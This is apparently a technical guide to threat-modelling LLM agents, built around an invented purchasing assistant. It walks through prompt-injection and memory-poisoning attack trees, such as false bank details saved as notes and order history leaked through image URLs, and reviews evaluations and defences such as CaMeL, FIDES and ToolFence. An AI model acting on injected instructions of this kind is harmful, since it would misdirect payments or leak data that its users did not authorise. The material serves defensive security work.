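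They then tested two of the ten. In the overload test, replayed attack traffic lengthened the interval between dashboard updates from 7 or 8 seconds to more than 13. In the memory poisoning test, they manually added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file. The agent concluded that it was under heavy attack and recorded network traffic for much longer, which produced very large files and slowed detection.

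The poisoning test shows that false history can change this agent's behaviour, but not how an attacker would get the records into the file. It also casts doubt on the scores. The researchers classed the test as knowledge-base poisoning, which they had rated lowest for ease of exploitation, yet they describe the attack as low-effort. With a rating of 3 instead of 1, the threat's score would rise from 9 to 27 and tie for first place.

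The layers were also hard to apply consistently. One table in the study assigns memory manipulation to the foundation models, and another assigns it to the agent framework. Supply chain compromise and attacks between agents also change layers. This matters if a team uses the layers to decide who is responsible for a fix.

Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 computer-generated records to train and test ASTRIDE's image models, setting aside a sixth for testing. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in an example diagram. Afterwards, it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool calls, and suggested defences. A second model improved similarly.

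These examples show that the models learned to produce the new categories, as expected after training on diagrams labelled with them. The evaluation gives no rates for threats correctly identified, missed or falsely reported on the test records, and no comparison with a human analyst or ordinary STRIDE. The training curves also showed signs of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples better than new ones. The claim that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy is therefore unproven.

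The evidence for the other extensions is weaker. ATFAA rests mainly on theory and a review by seven experts, and the paper calls for tests against real agents. Schneider draws on his own consulting work and sells assessments that use his method. He cites a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues in which users found attack-defence trees understandable and useful, but an understandable tree can still omit an important attack.

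None of these studies is a controlled comparison, so none shows that one method finds more threats than another. Such a comparison would give the same agent design, with known flaws, to teams of similar skill using different methods. It would count the flaws each team found, the false alarms and the hours spent. A single company can't easily do this, but it can record every threat found in later tests or incidents and check whether its threat model included it. If the missed threats are mostly chains of permitted steps, the team needs to trace more paths. If they mostly involve components the team forgot, a checklist such as MAESTRO's layers will probably help more.

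## A worked threat model of a purchasing assistant

This threat model identifies who can write to each of the purchasing assistant's inputs, then uses attack trees to work backwards from two harmful outcomes. All figures about the assistant are invented.

The analysis starts from the first version of the design, in which the payment tool accepts an amount and an account number from the model. The company keeps verified supplier records, with bank details confirmed by phone, but the assistant doesn't use them yet.

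### Assets, inputs and trust boundaries

| Data flow | Who can write or influence the text | Trust boundary | Asset at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox to model | Anyone who knows the address | Outside world to context window | The assistant's task |
| Team request to model | The twelve members of the team | Person to context window | Payments that the member may not authorise |
| Order records to model | The team, and suppliers if staff paste in their delivery remarks | Company database to context window | Confidential prices and quantities |
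| Model to notes | Anyone whose text is in the context window | One session to all later ones | Accuracy of the notes |
| Notes to model | Anyone whose text the assistant has processed in any session | Earlier session to current one | Every decision that relies on a note |
| Model to reply draft | Anyone whose text is in the context window | Model to team member, then to supplier | Order history |
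| Model to payment tool | Anyone whose text is in the context window | Model to bank | Money |

The notes count as outside text here, although only the assistant writes to them.

### An invoice query that discloses order history

Schneider warns that a root story without a plausible attacker is usually "not a threat, just a worry". Here the attacker is a supplier who wants to know what the company pays a competitor. The supplier emails to ask whether an invoice has been paid, and also asks for details of other orders. A team member asks the assistant to draft a reply.

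- Goal: the supplier obtains a competitor's order history (AND)
  - The email enters the context window
  - The model adds the order history to its task (OR)
    - The email contains an explicit instruction
    - The email asks for the figures as if they were needed to settle the invoice
  - The order lookup returns other suppliers' orders **← cut here**
  - The history leaves the company (OR)
    - A member of the team sends the draft without noticing the extra figures
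    - The screen that displays the draft loads an image whose web address contains the figures

The lookup is the best place to intervene because every attack path depends on it. Filtering out explicit instructions would not stop the polite request, and careful reading of drafts would not stop the image. If the harness restricts the lookup to the supplier whose email the assistant is answering, the model has no competitor's figures to disclose. The harness must identify that supplier from the sender's verified address, because an attacker could persuade the model to choose a different one.

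Under this restriction, a team member who wants to compare two suppliers' prices has to do so in a separate session, with no supplier's email in the context window. A smaller risk remains, because a criminal who takes over a supplier's real mailbox could still obtain that supplier's own orders.

### A bank-details note that a colleague uses three weeks later

In the second story, a fraudster poses as a supplier to get the company's next payment. On day 1, the fraudster sends an email claiming that the supplier's bank details have changed. On day 22, a colleague who never saw the email asks the assistant to pay the month's invoices.

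- Goal: the payment run pays the fraudster (AND)
  - The assistant saves the new account number on day 1
  - The note is still there on day 22 (AND)
    - No expiry rule has removed it
    - Nobody has corrected it
  - The colleague's session retrieves the note
  - The payment tool accepts an account number from the model **← cut here**
  - Nobody stops the payment (OR)
    - The invoice is below the unattended limit
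    - The person approving it sees only the supplier's name and the amount

In this design, the payment tool accepts a supplier number instead of an account number and looks up the account in the verified records. The false note then has no effect on the payment. The same change stops a fraud within one session and prevents losses from outdated notes and misread digits.

It also gives the fraudster a new target, the verified record. The false note could put the fraudster's bank details there if a team member asks the assistant for the supplier's details and copies the answer into the record. The tree therefore needs another branch for changes to the record, with its own control.

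### Ranking the two paths

For a rough ranking, the team multiplies the expected number of successful attacks per year by the loss from each. These figures are for the original design, before either cut.

| Invented figures | Order history disclosed | Fraudster paid |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | 2 | 1 |
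| Loss per success | 1,500 pounds | 4,800 pounds |
| Expected yearly loss | 3,000 pounds | 4,800 pounds |

The payment fraud ranks first, but not securely. If its chance of success were 1% instead of 2%, the order would reverse.

Published experiments do little to narrow that chance. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents to plant false memories in assistants, then tested the assistants in new conversations without those documents. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence an agent's actions. When the task was close to the attacker's goal, the full attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded up to 66% of the time. The purchasing assistant's figure could therefore be far above 2%, depending on the model and how well the attacker prepares.

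Suppose the team lowers the unattended payment limit from 5,000 to 500 pounds. A person must now approve the 4,800-pound invoice, so the expected loss depends on how often that person fails to notice that the account number is wrong.

| Unattended limit | Approver misses the wrong account | Disclosure, per year | Payment fraud, per year | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pounds | Nobody checks | 3,000 pounds | 4,800 pounds | Payment fraud |
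| 500 pounds | 10% of the time | 3,000 pounds | 480 pounds | Disclosure |
| 500 pounds | 80% of the time | 3,000 pounds | 3,840 pounds | Payment fraud |

The ranking changes only if the approver misses fewer than 62.5% of wrong accounts (3,000 ÷ 4,800). The approver is unlikely to do that well if the approval screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount, since both are genuine. A fraudster could also target invoices below 500 pounds, which would still be paid without approval, but each would bring in at most a tenth as much.

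The lower limit also takes up staff time. If 240 of the team's 300 monthly invoices are between 500 and 5,000 pounds, it adds about eleven approvals per working day, and people who approve that many may stop reading the requests. Taking the account from the verified records protects against the false note without adding approvals, so the team makes that change and keeps the 5,000-pound limit.

### Requirements that someone can test

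The requirements below each specify something a tester can observe. "The assistant must ignore malicious instructions" is a poor requirement because no code can enforce it and no finite test can confirm it.

| Requirement | What it prevents | Release test |
|---|---|---|
| No text from an email, note or order record may set a payee | Payment to a false account, however the number arrived | Call the payment tool with an account number; it must refuse |
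| While answering a supplier, the assistant can look up only that supplier's orders | Disclosure of competitors' orders | Request another supplier's order; the lookup must return nothing |
| The draft screen loads nothing from outside the company | A leak through an image address | Open a draft containing an outside image; the network log must show no request |
| Two people must approve a change to verified bank details, and one must first phone a number already on file | Fraud against the verified record | Try to save a change with one approval; the system must refuse |
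| Unattended payments may not exceed 5,000 pounds in a day | A series of payments that are each below the limit | Reach the limit, then request one more payment; it must wait for approval |
| No note may contain bank details | A colleague copying a false number from the assistant's answer | Run the multi-session test described below |

Testers run the first five tests without the language model, using the tools and screens directly, as an attacker who had fully taken over the model would. A single violation blocks the release. The phone call is the exception, because software can record someone's claim to have made the call but cannot prove that they did. The rule about notes is harder to test because the assistant may reword what it saves, for example by writing the digits as words.

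*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports putting rules in code where possible. It tested nine sets of defences against an automated attacker that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, those were fixed secrets embedded in the system. Order history is harder for a filter to recognise because a model could paraphrase it, but restricting the lookup avoids that difficulty.

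Schneider recommends recording which tree node each control protects, because a team that later aligns its controls with a standard may delete any that the standard doesn't include. For example, transaction caps are a core control in the July 2026 version of the AIUC-1 certification standard, so an auditor would normally ask about the daily limit but not about source labels on retrieved text.

### Accepted risks

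A named person has to accept each remaining risk, and that person should be the one responsible for whatever the company could lose. The assistant's developer can explain a risk but has no authority to accept a loss of the finance team's money.

| Remaining risk | Accepted by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal with access to a supplier's mailbox learns that supplier's own order history | Head of purchasing | The mailbox probably contains most of it already |
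| A false delivery claim leads to early payment of a genuine supplier, up to 5,000 pounds a day | Finance director | The company can usually recover the money or deduct it from a later invoice |
| A wrong delivery date in the notes gets into a reply | Finance team manager | A member of the team reads each draft, and a mistake is cheap to correct |

Each acceptance expires on a set date, or earlier if the team reopens the threat model. For example, the finance director's acceptance depends on the daily limit, so raising that limit requires a new signature.

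### A real evaluation with 2,310 runs

Tests that involve the model need many runs because its output varies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) shows how to organise such tests. The researchers, from NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, tested an NVIDIA research assistant that searches documents and the web, then writes a report in a fixed series of steps.

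They began with 22 threat scenarios. Each one specified where the attack text enters, what the attacker wants, where to look for its effects, how to score them and what a successful attack would produce. The scenario did not include the attack text itself, so testers could try new attacks without changing the scenario. The team paired every scenario with 21 attacks and ran each pair five times:

22 × 21 × 5 = 2,310 runs

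Scoring every run at three points in the workflow gave 6,930 measurements.

To test attacks hidden in documents or web pages, the researchers inserted the text directly into the search results. This showed whether the later steps resisted the attack, but not whether a search would have returned the malicious document. Testers of the purchasing assistant could similarly put a false note directly into storage. This would quickly test the payment step, but not whether the assistant would save such a note itself.

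At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, attacks from outside sources scored an average of 0.38 after the first summary and 0.17 in the final report, so the later steps removed some of the attacker's content. The researchers then added rules to the agent's prompt for a few scenarios in which it had been consistently vulnerable. The average score fell by about half, but at least one attack still fully succeeded in each of them. A payment system needs to be judged by its worst result, because one successful attack is enough to lose the money.

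Language models did much of the scoring. On a sample of 99 reports, the automated judge gave the same score as a human 76.8% of the time and a lower score 14.1% of the time, so it may have missed some successes. Testers of the purchasing assistant can avoid this problem by comparing the account number in each payment with the verified record.

The evaluation leaves out much of what matters for the purchasing assistant. The research assistant had read-only tools, and no attack spanned multiple conversations. The two scenarios labeled "memory poisoning" placed false facts in retrieved text during a single run, which is not memory poisoning as the term is used here.

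### What zero failures can prove

No attack succeeded in three of the scenarios, each of which was run 105 times. The true success rate could still be above zero, and estimating how high it could be is the same problem medical researchers face when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect.

If each trial has a probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the solution in general form, which for a 95% bound is

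*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and warns that finding no events does not show that there is no risk.

If the 105 runs were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 2.9%. But they used only 21 different attacks, five times each. If repeating an attack always gave the same result, there would be only 21 independent trials, and the exact upper bound would be 13%.

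By the same rule, a team needs about 300 independent attacks without a failure to put the bound at 1%. An attacker who keeps trying can still exploit a 1% failure rate.

Even a very large test does not cover an attacker who adapts. The bound applies only to future attacks drawn from the same pool as the test attacks. A real attacker learns from failures and looks for whatever the test left out. In the evaluation of the code-based filter, 3/*n* would give a bound of 0.02% for 15,000 attacks, but these were not independent trials because the attacker developed its attacks from earlier ones.

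*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. In this Google DeepMind study, 16 AI agents worked together on attacks, sharing notes and their best attempts. When the agents ran on any of three smaller Gemini models, they failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts allowed in each. From that result, the 3/*n* rule would put the bound at 3% of scenarios. But when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts, and in 34% with the full budget of up to 320.

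The researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, and the attacker tried to trigger harmless but irrelevant tool calls, which a model may resist less than an obvious theft. The figures therefore can't be used to predict how often a fraudster would succeed, but they show that a clean result can depend on the strength of the test attacker.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a sequence of attacks suited to release testing. It starts with existing attacks, moves to versions that look less like instructions, and finally gives an automated attacker ten rounds to revise its text against the defence being tested. A defence that cleans up incoming text showed a noticeable failure rate only at the last stage. A team using this sequence should report which attacker it used and how many attempts it allowed, and repeat the test when a stronger attacker becomes available.

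### A test that spans several sessions

A test of the path from the day-1 email to the day-22 payment has to send the attack through memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this. It adds attack text to a single tool result, then gives the agent further tasks, each with a fresh context window. After the attack, it checks whether the memory contains the planted content, even if reworded or incomplete, and whether the agent retrieves it and acts on it in later sessions. Its 155 task sequences cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging.

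All five memory systems tested on the benchmark were vulnerable. The benchmark also tracks copies of poisoned notes, because an agent that acts on one may save another.

For the purchasing assistant, the test would go as follows:

1. Testers fill the notes with fifty sessions of ordinary work, so that the false note has to compete with genuine ones.
2. One user asks the assistant to deal with the day's emails, including the false bank details. Testers search the notes for the account number in any form.
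3. Testers delete the email, move the system's clock forward three weeks, and run ordinary sessions for other users.
4. A second user requests the payment run. Testers record whether the assistant retrieves the note and which account a simulated bank receives.
5. Testers delete the original note and repeat the payment run to look for copies.

The assistant passes if no note contains the account number and every payment goes to the account in the verified record. Testers need to check both, because the payment tool would send the money to the right account even if the rule about notes failed.

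A pass could also mean that the attack never reached the assistant, as happened in one of Leong's early trials. Testers should repeat the sequence on a copy with both protections switched off. If the false payment doesn't happen there either, the test isn't working.

In the final run, the supplier really has changed banks. Two team members confirm the new details and update the verified record, and the next payment must go to the new account. An assistant that keeps paying the supplier's closed account has also failed, so a finance team needs to know before release whether its safeguards make the assistant less useful. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure this for the prompt rules they added to the research assistant.

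## Design controls against goal hijack

The purchasing assistant's payment tool now takes bank accounts only from the verified records, so even an attacker who fully controls the model cannot choose where the money goes. Other controls reduce the chance that an attacker gains control of the model.

### Controls that only lower the odds

Developers can train a model to follow the ranking of roles in its prompt, an approach called instruction hierarchy. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that its origin stands out, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. A filter, usually another model, removes suspicious instructions before the agent reads them.

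*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods generally rely on a model's learned behaviour. Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks broke defences of all these kinds.

*ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, tested several of these defences on the model Qwen3-max. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time with no defence, 11.2% with spotlighting and 0.8% with a filter called PromptArmor. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, the rates were 76.3%, 74.4% and 60.3%. PromptArmor was therefore much less effective on AgentLAB than on AgentDojo.

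Neither defence greatly reduced the agent's performance on ordinary AgentDojo tasks. The agent completed 66.3% of them with no defence, 70.1% with spotlighting and 63.2% with PromptArmor. Both are reasonable additions to most designs, provided that the safety of irreversible actions doesn't depend on them.

### Six patterns that limit what untrusted text can do

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that the model will fail to resist some attacks. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, its design must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action that can harm the system or its surroundings. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so each of their six patterns restricts what the agent can do.

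In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so text in a tool's output cannot influence it. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to a customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings. The person making the request can still trigger any action on the list, so every action must be safe for that person to use.

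A plan-then-execute agent chooses all its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

Map-reduce suits tasks that involve many documents. A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no, and a second step combines the answers. If the task is to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent handles the other files. This works only if the second step uses no language model or accepts only answers that pass a strict check, such as being a number.

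In the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's answer is stored in a variable, and the privileged model can pass the variable's name to a tool without seeing the contents. Ordinary software fills in the value when the call runs. If the task is to send a message to an email address found in a document, an attacker who controls the document cannot change the task but can supply a different address.

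Code-then-execute extends this idea. The privileged model writes a complete program, which can contain conditions, loops and calls to quarantined models. Untrusted text can change the values the program handles and which branches run, but it cannot add a new branch.

Context minimisation removes text from the context window once the agent no longer needs it. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and try to talk it into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's message, and then has the model write a reply from the results. The customer can still influence the query, and anyone who can write to the database can influence the reply. This pattern helps against direct injection, which plan-then-execute does not prevent.

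A designer can combine the patterns. The purchasing assistant could sort the morning's emails with map-reduce and follow a fixed plan for each payment run.

### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a code-then-execute system that also checks the data going into each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. Suppose a member of the finance team asks the purchasing assistant to pay the invoice that the supplier Harlow Paper emailed today.

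1. The privileged model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the invoice number, looks up the matching order and pays Harlow Paper.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only the invoice number.
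3. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, stating where the value came from and who may read it. In CaMeL, these records are known as capabilities.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, its arguments and their capabilities. It then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

An instruction in the email to make a second payment has no effect because the program has no line for one. But if the email contains the wrong invoice number, the program still runs as planned, using that number. Separating the models does not prevent this, so the designer also needs a policy. For this payment, the policy might require the supplier to come from the team member's request and the amount from the order record.

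CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time while the program is running, so a program could complete nine steps before a policy blocks the tenth. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it calls any tool. It converts the program into a map of every state the program could reach, then uses a model checker, which searches the map for violations of a rule. A rule might forbid payments whose recipient or amount is derived from untrusted text, or require a particular confirmation before an action.

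If the checker finds a path that breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can try to repair the program. The method may consider loop behaviour that cannot actually occur, so it can reject some safe programs. It also cannot check values known only at runtime, so CaMeL must still check those.

### FIDES and the label rule

A plan fixed in advance cannot change when the agent learns something unexpected. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes but restricts its actions based on what it has read.

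Each piece of data has a label with two parts. One records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists who may read it. When the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* combines theirs:

trust(*z*) = U if either *x* or *y* is U, and T otherwise

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

In FIDES, an output therefore takes the trust level of its least trusted input, and only people who may read every input may read the output. The rule is deliberately cautious. FIDES does not determine which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so one untrusted sentence in the context window makes the whole answer untrusted.

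Two policies use these labels. The first allows consequential actions only in a trusted context, so the decision to act cannot be based on untrusted text. The second allows data to be sent only to people permitted to read it.

Suppose supplier A emails about an invoice and asks for supplier B's prices, as in the worked threat model, and the assistant can access both suppliers' orders.

| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
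|---|---|---|
| A's email | Untrusted | Team, A |
| A's order record | Trusted | Team, A |
| B's order record | Trusted | Team |
| Reply based on A's email and A's order | Untrusted | Team, A |
| Reply that also uses B's order | Untrusted | Team |

The first reply can go to A, but the second cannot, because A is not allowed to read B's order, no matter how persuasive A's email was.

Because of the trust label, the policy on consequential actions blocks every payment once A's email is in the context window, even the one A is owed. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context. When a tool returns data less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

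The planning model can then pass the variable to a tool without reading it, have an isolated model extract something from it, or open it. Opening it makes the context untrusted from then on. To pay A, the planning model has the isolated model extract the invoice number, then passes the number to the payment tool without reading it. The context stays trusted, and the payment tool takes the account and the amount from the company's own records.

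Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on information in the text. FIDES lets the planning model query the isolated model for a restricted answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it. An attacker can still make the answer false and get an unwanted meeting added to the calendar.

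Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as part of the company's Agent Framework, so developers no longer have to build label tracking from scratch, though they still have to decide which sources to trust.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Their basic planner puts everything it reads into the context window. The last four columns show the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

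| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic | On | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against either planner, so the security came from the checks. Under those checks, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by an average of about 8 percentage points and by 16 points with the reasoning model o1. Even so, FIDES with checks on completed only about half of the banking tasks, whereas the basic planner without protection completed nearly all of them.

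The zeros depend on how Costa and colleagues counted attacks and labelled data. AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES with checks on, which they discounted after inspection, partly because their policies permitted some of the actions. More importantly, they labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A finance team has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. If it marked order records as trusted and forgot that staff paste suppliers' remarks into them, FIDES would treat those remarks as trusted too.

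In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own system, Randori.

| System and model | Policy checks | Tasks completed, of 48 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | On | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 | 0 of 357 |
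| Randori, GPT-5.2 | On | 36 | 2 of 432 |

Without policy checks, CaMeL still stopped almost every attack, but FIDES did not. This is probably because FIDES lets the planning model open an untrusted variable and then change its plan, while CaMeL's model has already written the program before any untrusted data is read. Turning on CaMeL's checks stopped the few remaining attacks but roughly halved the number of completed tasks.

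The policy checks are still worth having. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the program would never contain, so the architecture alone was enough. The checks matter in the other 47, where the planned calls could do the harm, as they could whenever the purchasing assistant pays an invoice. The results are also uncertain, because the sample is small (the 37.5% completion rate has a margin of about 27 percentage points either way) and some of the CaMeL runs never finished.

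Randori keeps its checks on but lets a program explicitly approve a piece of untrusted data for a particular use. This step, called endorsement, explains part of its higher completion rate. Using MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 of the 48 tasks with endorsement and 26 without. Endorsement also let through the two successful attacks on GPT-5.2.

*ToolFence* includes another test of CaMeL, again by the developers of a competing system. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, CaMeL completed 43.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3% with no defence, and no attacks succeeded. However, 35.2% of the multi-step attacks in AgentLAB succeeded, as did 12.3% of the attacks in MCPTox, where attackers tamper with tools. In CaMeL's threat model, the user, the planning model and the tools are trusted, so its guarantee does not cover a tool with a malicious description. A team that connects the purchasing assistant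 to an outside supplier's tool has to vet that tool separately.

### Gaps in the guarantees

A guarantee also depends on software that tracks every flow of data correctly. Garby and colleagues found several flaws in CaMeL's interpreter. In one, a program could reveal a secret by skipping a step, because the interpreter labelled only the variables that the program had changed. In another, inserting untrusted values into text made them count as trusted. The interpreter therefore needs the same careful review as the payment tool. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about a program, and proved that the interpreter spreads labels correctly.

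The privileged model can also write a bad program without having read anything malicious. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, CaMeL's model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. The file's contents determined which branches ran, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions. A team can reduce this risk by rejecting programs that contain tools the request does not need.

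A system of agents can be insecure even when each agent is secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained a hidden instruction. The coordinator and the database agent safely handled the database text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into a written request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

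The same thing could happen to a purchasing assistant split into an invoice reader and a payer, if the reader sends the payer instructions in ordinary sentences. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The separation made the agents somewhat less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models. For the purchasing assistant, a simpler solution is to let the invoice reader pass on only an invoice number and a supplier number.

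### Least agency and authorisation for each action

Least privilege limits an agent's access to what its task needs, and least agency does the same for its autonomy. The purchasing assistant might need access to the payment system but not the freedom to decide when to pay. Microsoft's rule of thumb, which is similar to David C's test, is that anything an agent can do in response to a user's prompt can also result from a model's mistake or an injected instruction. If the team would not want a stranger to trigger an action, the assistant should not be able to take it on its own.

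Applied to the purchasing assistant, this leads to limits like these:

- It starts a payment run only when a member of the team asks for one, never because an email arrived.
- It can pay an invoice only if the invoice matches an open order, and it cannot create orders or suppliers.
- It stops after a fixed number of steps and asks for help instead of searching for another way to finish.

Each limit has a drawback. For instance, if the assistant cannot act when an email arrives, someone has to remember to start the payment run.

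OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not establish which specific actions someone has authorised. The design therefore also needs a check on each action.

Before the agent reads any outside data, *ToolFence* uses a language model to translate the user's request into a list of permitted calls. In each call, sensitive arguments must exactly match a value in the request or in a trusted record, and derived arguments must come from a named field in the output of a named tool. The agent can choose the remaining arguments freely. Each permission also has a limited number of uses.

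If a user asks for one payment of 100 dollars to a company called BillPay, the system permits only that payment, once. An injected instruction to send the money to someone else fails because the recipient does not match, and a repeat of the payment fails because the agent has used up its permission. Ordinary code makes both checks, so no wording in an email can affect them.

Derived arguments need more care. If the purchasing assistant's permission took the amount from the supplier's email, the supplier would control that amount. The permission should take it from the order record instead.

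The initial list may omit a step the task needs. *ToolFence* then uses a separate language model to decide whether to grant the missing permission, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the fixed checks removed. A finance team could accept the model's approval for looking up an order but require a person to approve any new payment permission.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, *ToolFence* completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks and let no attacks through. That is close to the rate with no defence and much higher than CaMeL's in the same test. On AgentLAB, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded. These are the developers' own results, so they need an independent rerun like the one Garby and colleagues did for CaMeL.

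### The Rule of Two

Many teams will not build an interpreter or a label system. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test of a design. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change the state of something or communicate with the outside world.

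If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but property C also includes changing state, so the rule covers false payments as well as stolen data. The purchasing assistant has all three properties because it reads suppliers' emails, has access to confidential orders and pays invoices. The team could remove A by accepting emails only from trustworthy senders, although a criminal might have taken over a supplier's mailbox. It could remove B by giving the assistant only invented data, but the assistant would then be useful only for testing. Or it could restrict C by having a person confirm each payment.

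An agent can also change its combination of properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet without access to anything private, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages remain in the context window.

The rule is too simple to distinguish a five-pound payment from a five-million-pound one. It also applies to a single session, so a team could overlook untrusted input in a session that opens no emails but loads a note based on one. Meta says that the rule supplements least privilege and does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The rule works best as an early check, before the team has spent time on a design that needs all three properties.

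### Human approval

Both the Rule of Two and label systems send difficult cases to a person. How well this works depends on how many requests that person receives and whether the approval screen shows enough to reveal an attack.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how many approvals different designs need. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, adds two features to FIDES. It gives the planning model the policies, so the model can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily, and it lets the model ask a person to endorse a document instead of approving each action separately. The following AgentDojo results are for o3-mini. Approvals are totaled across all the tasks each agent completed.

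| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels reduce the number of approvals because a person only has to review actions that the policy cannot clear. For a finance team, this may be a stronger reason to use labels than the security results, since a conventional agent that asks about every payment saves little work.

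Endorsement can further reduce the number of approvals. If an email contains ten tasks, a person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the whole email then becomes trusted, including any sentence the person overlooked. Endorsement suits a short document that someone can read in full, but separate approvals are safer for payments.

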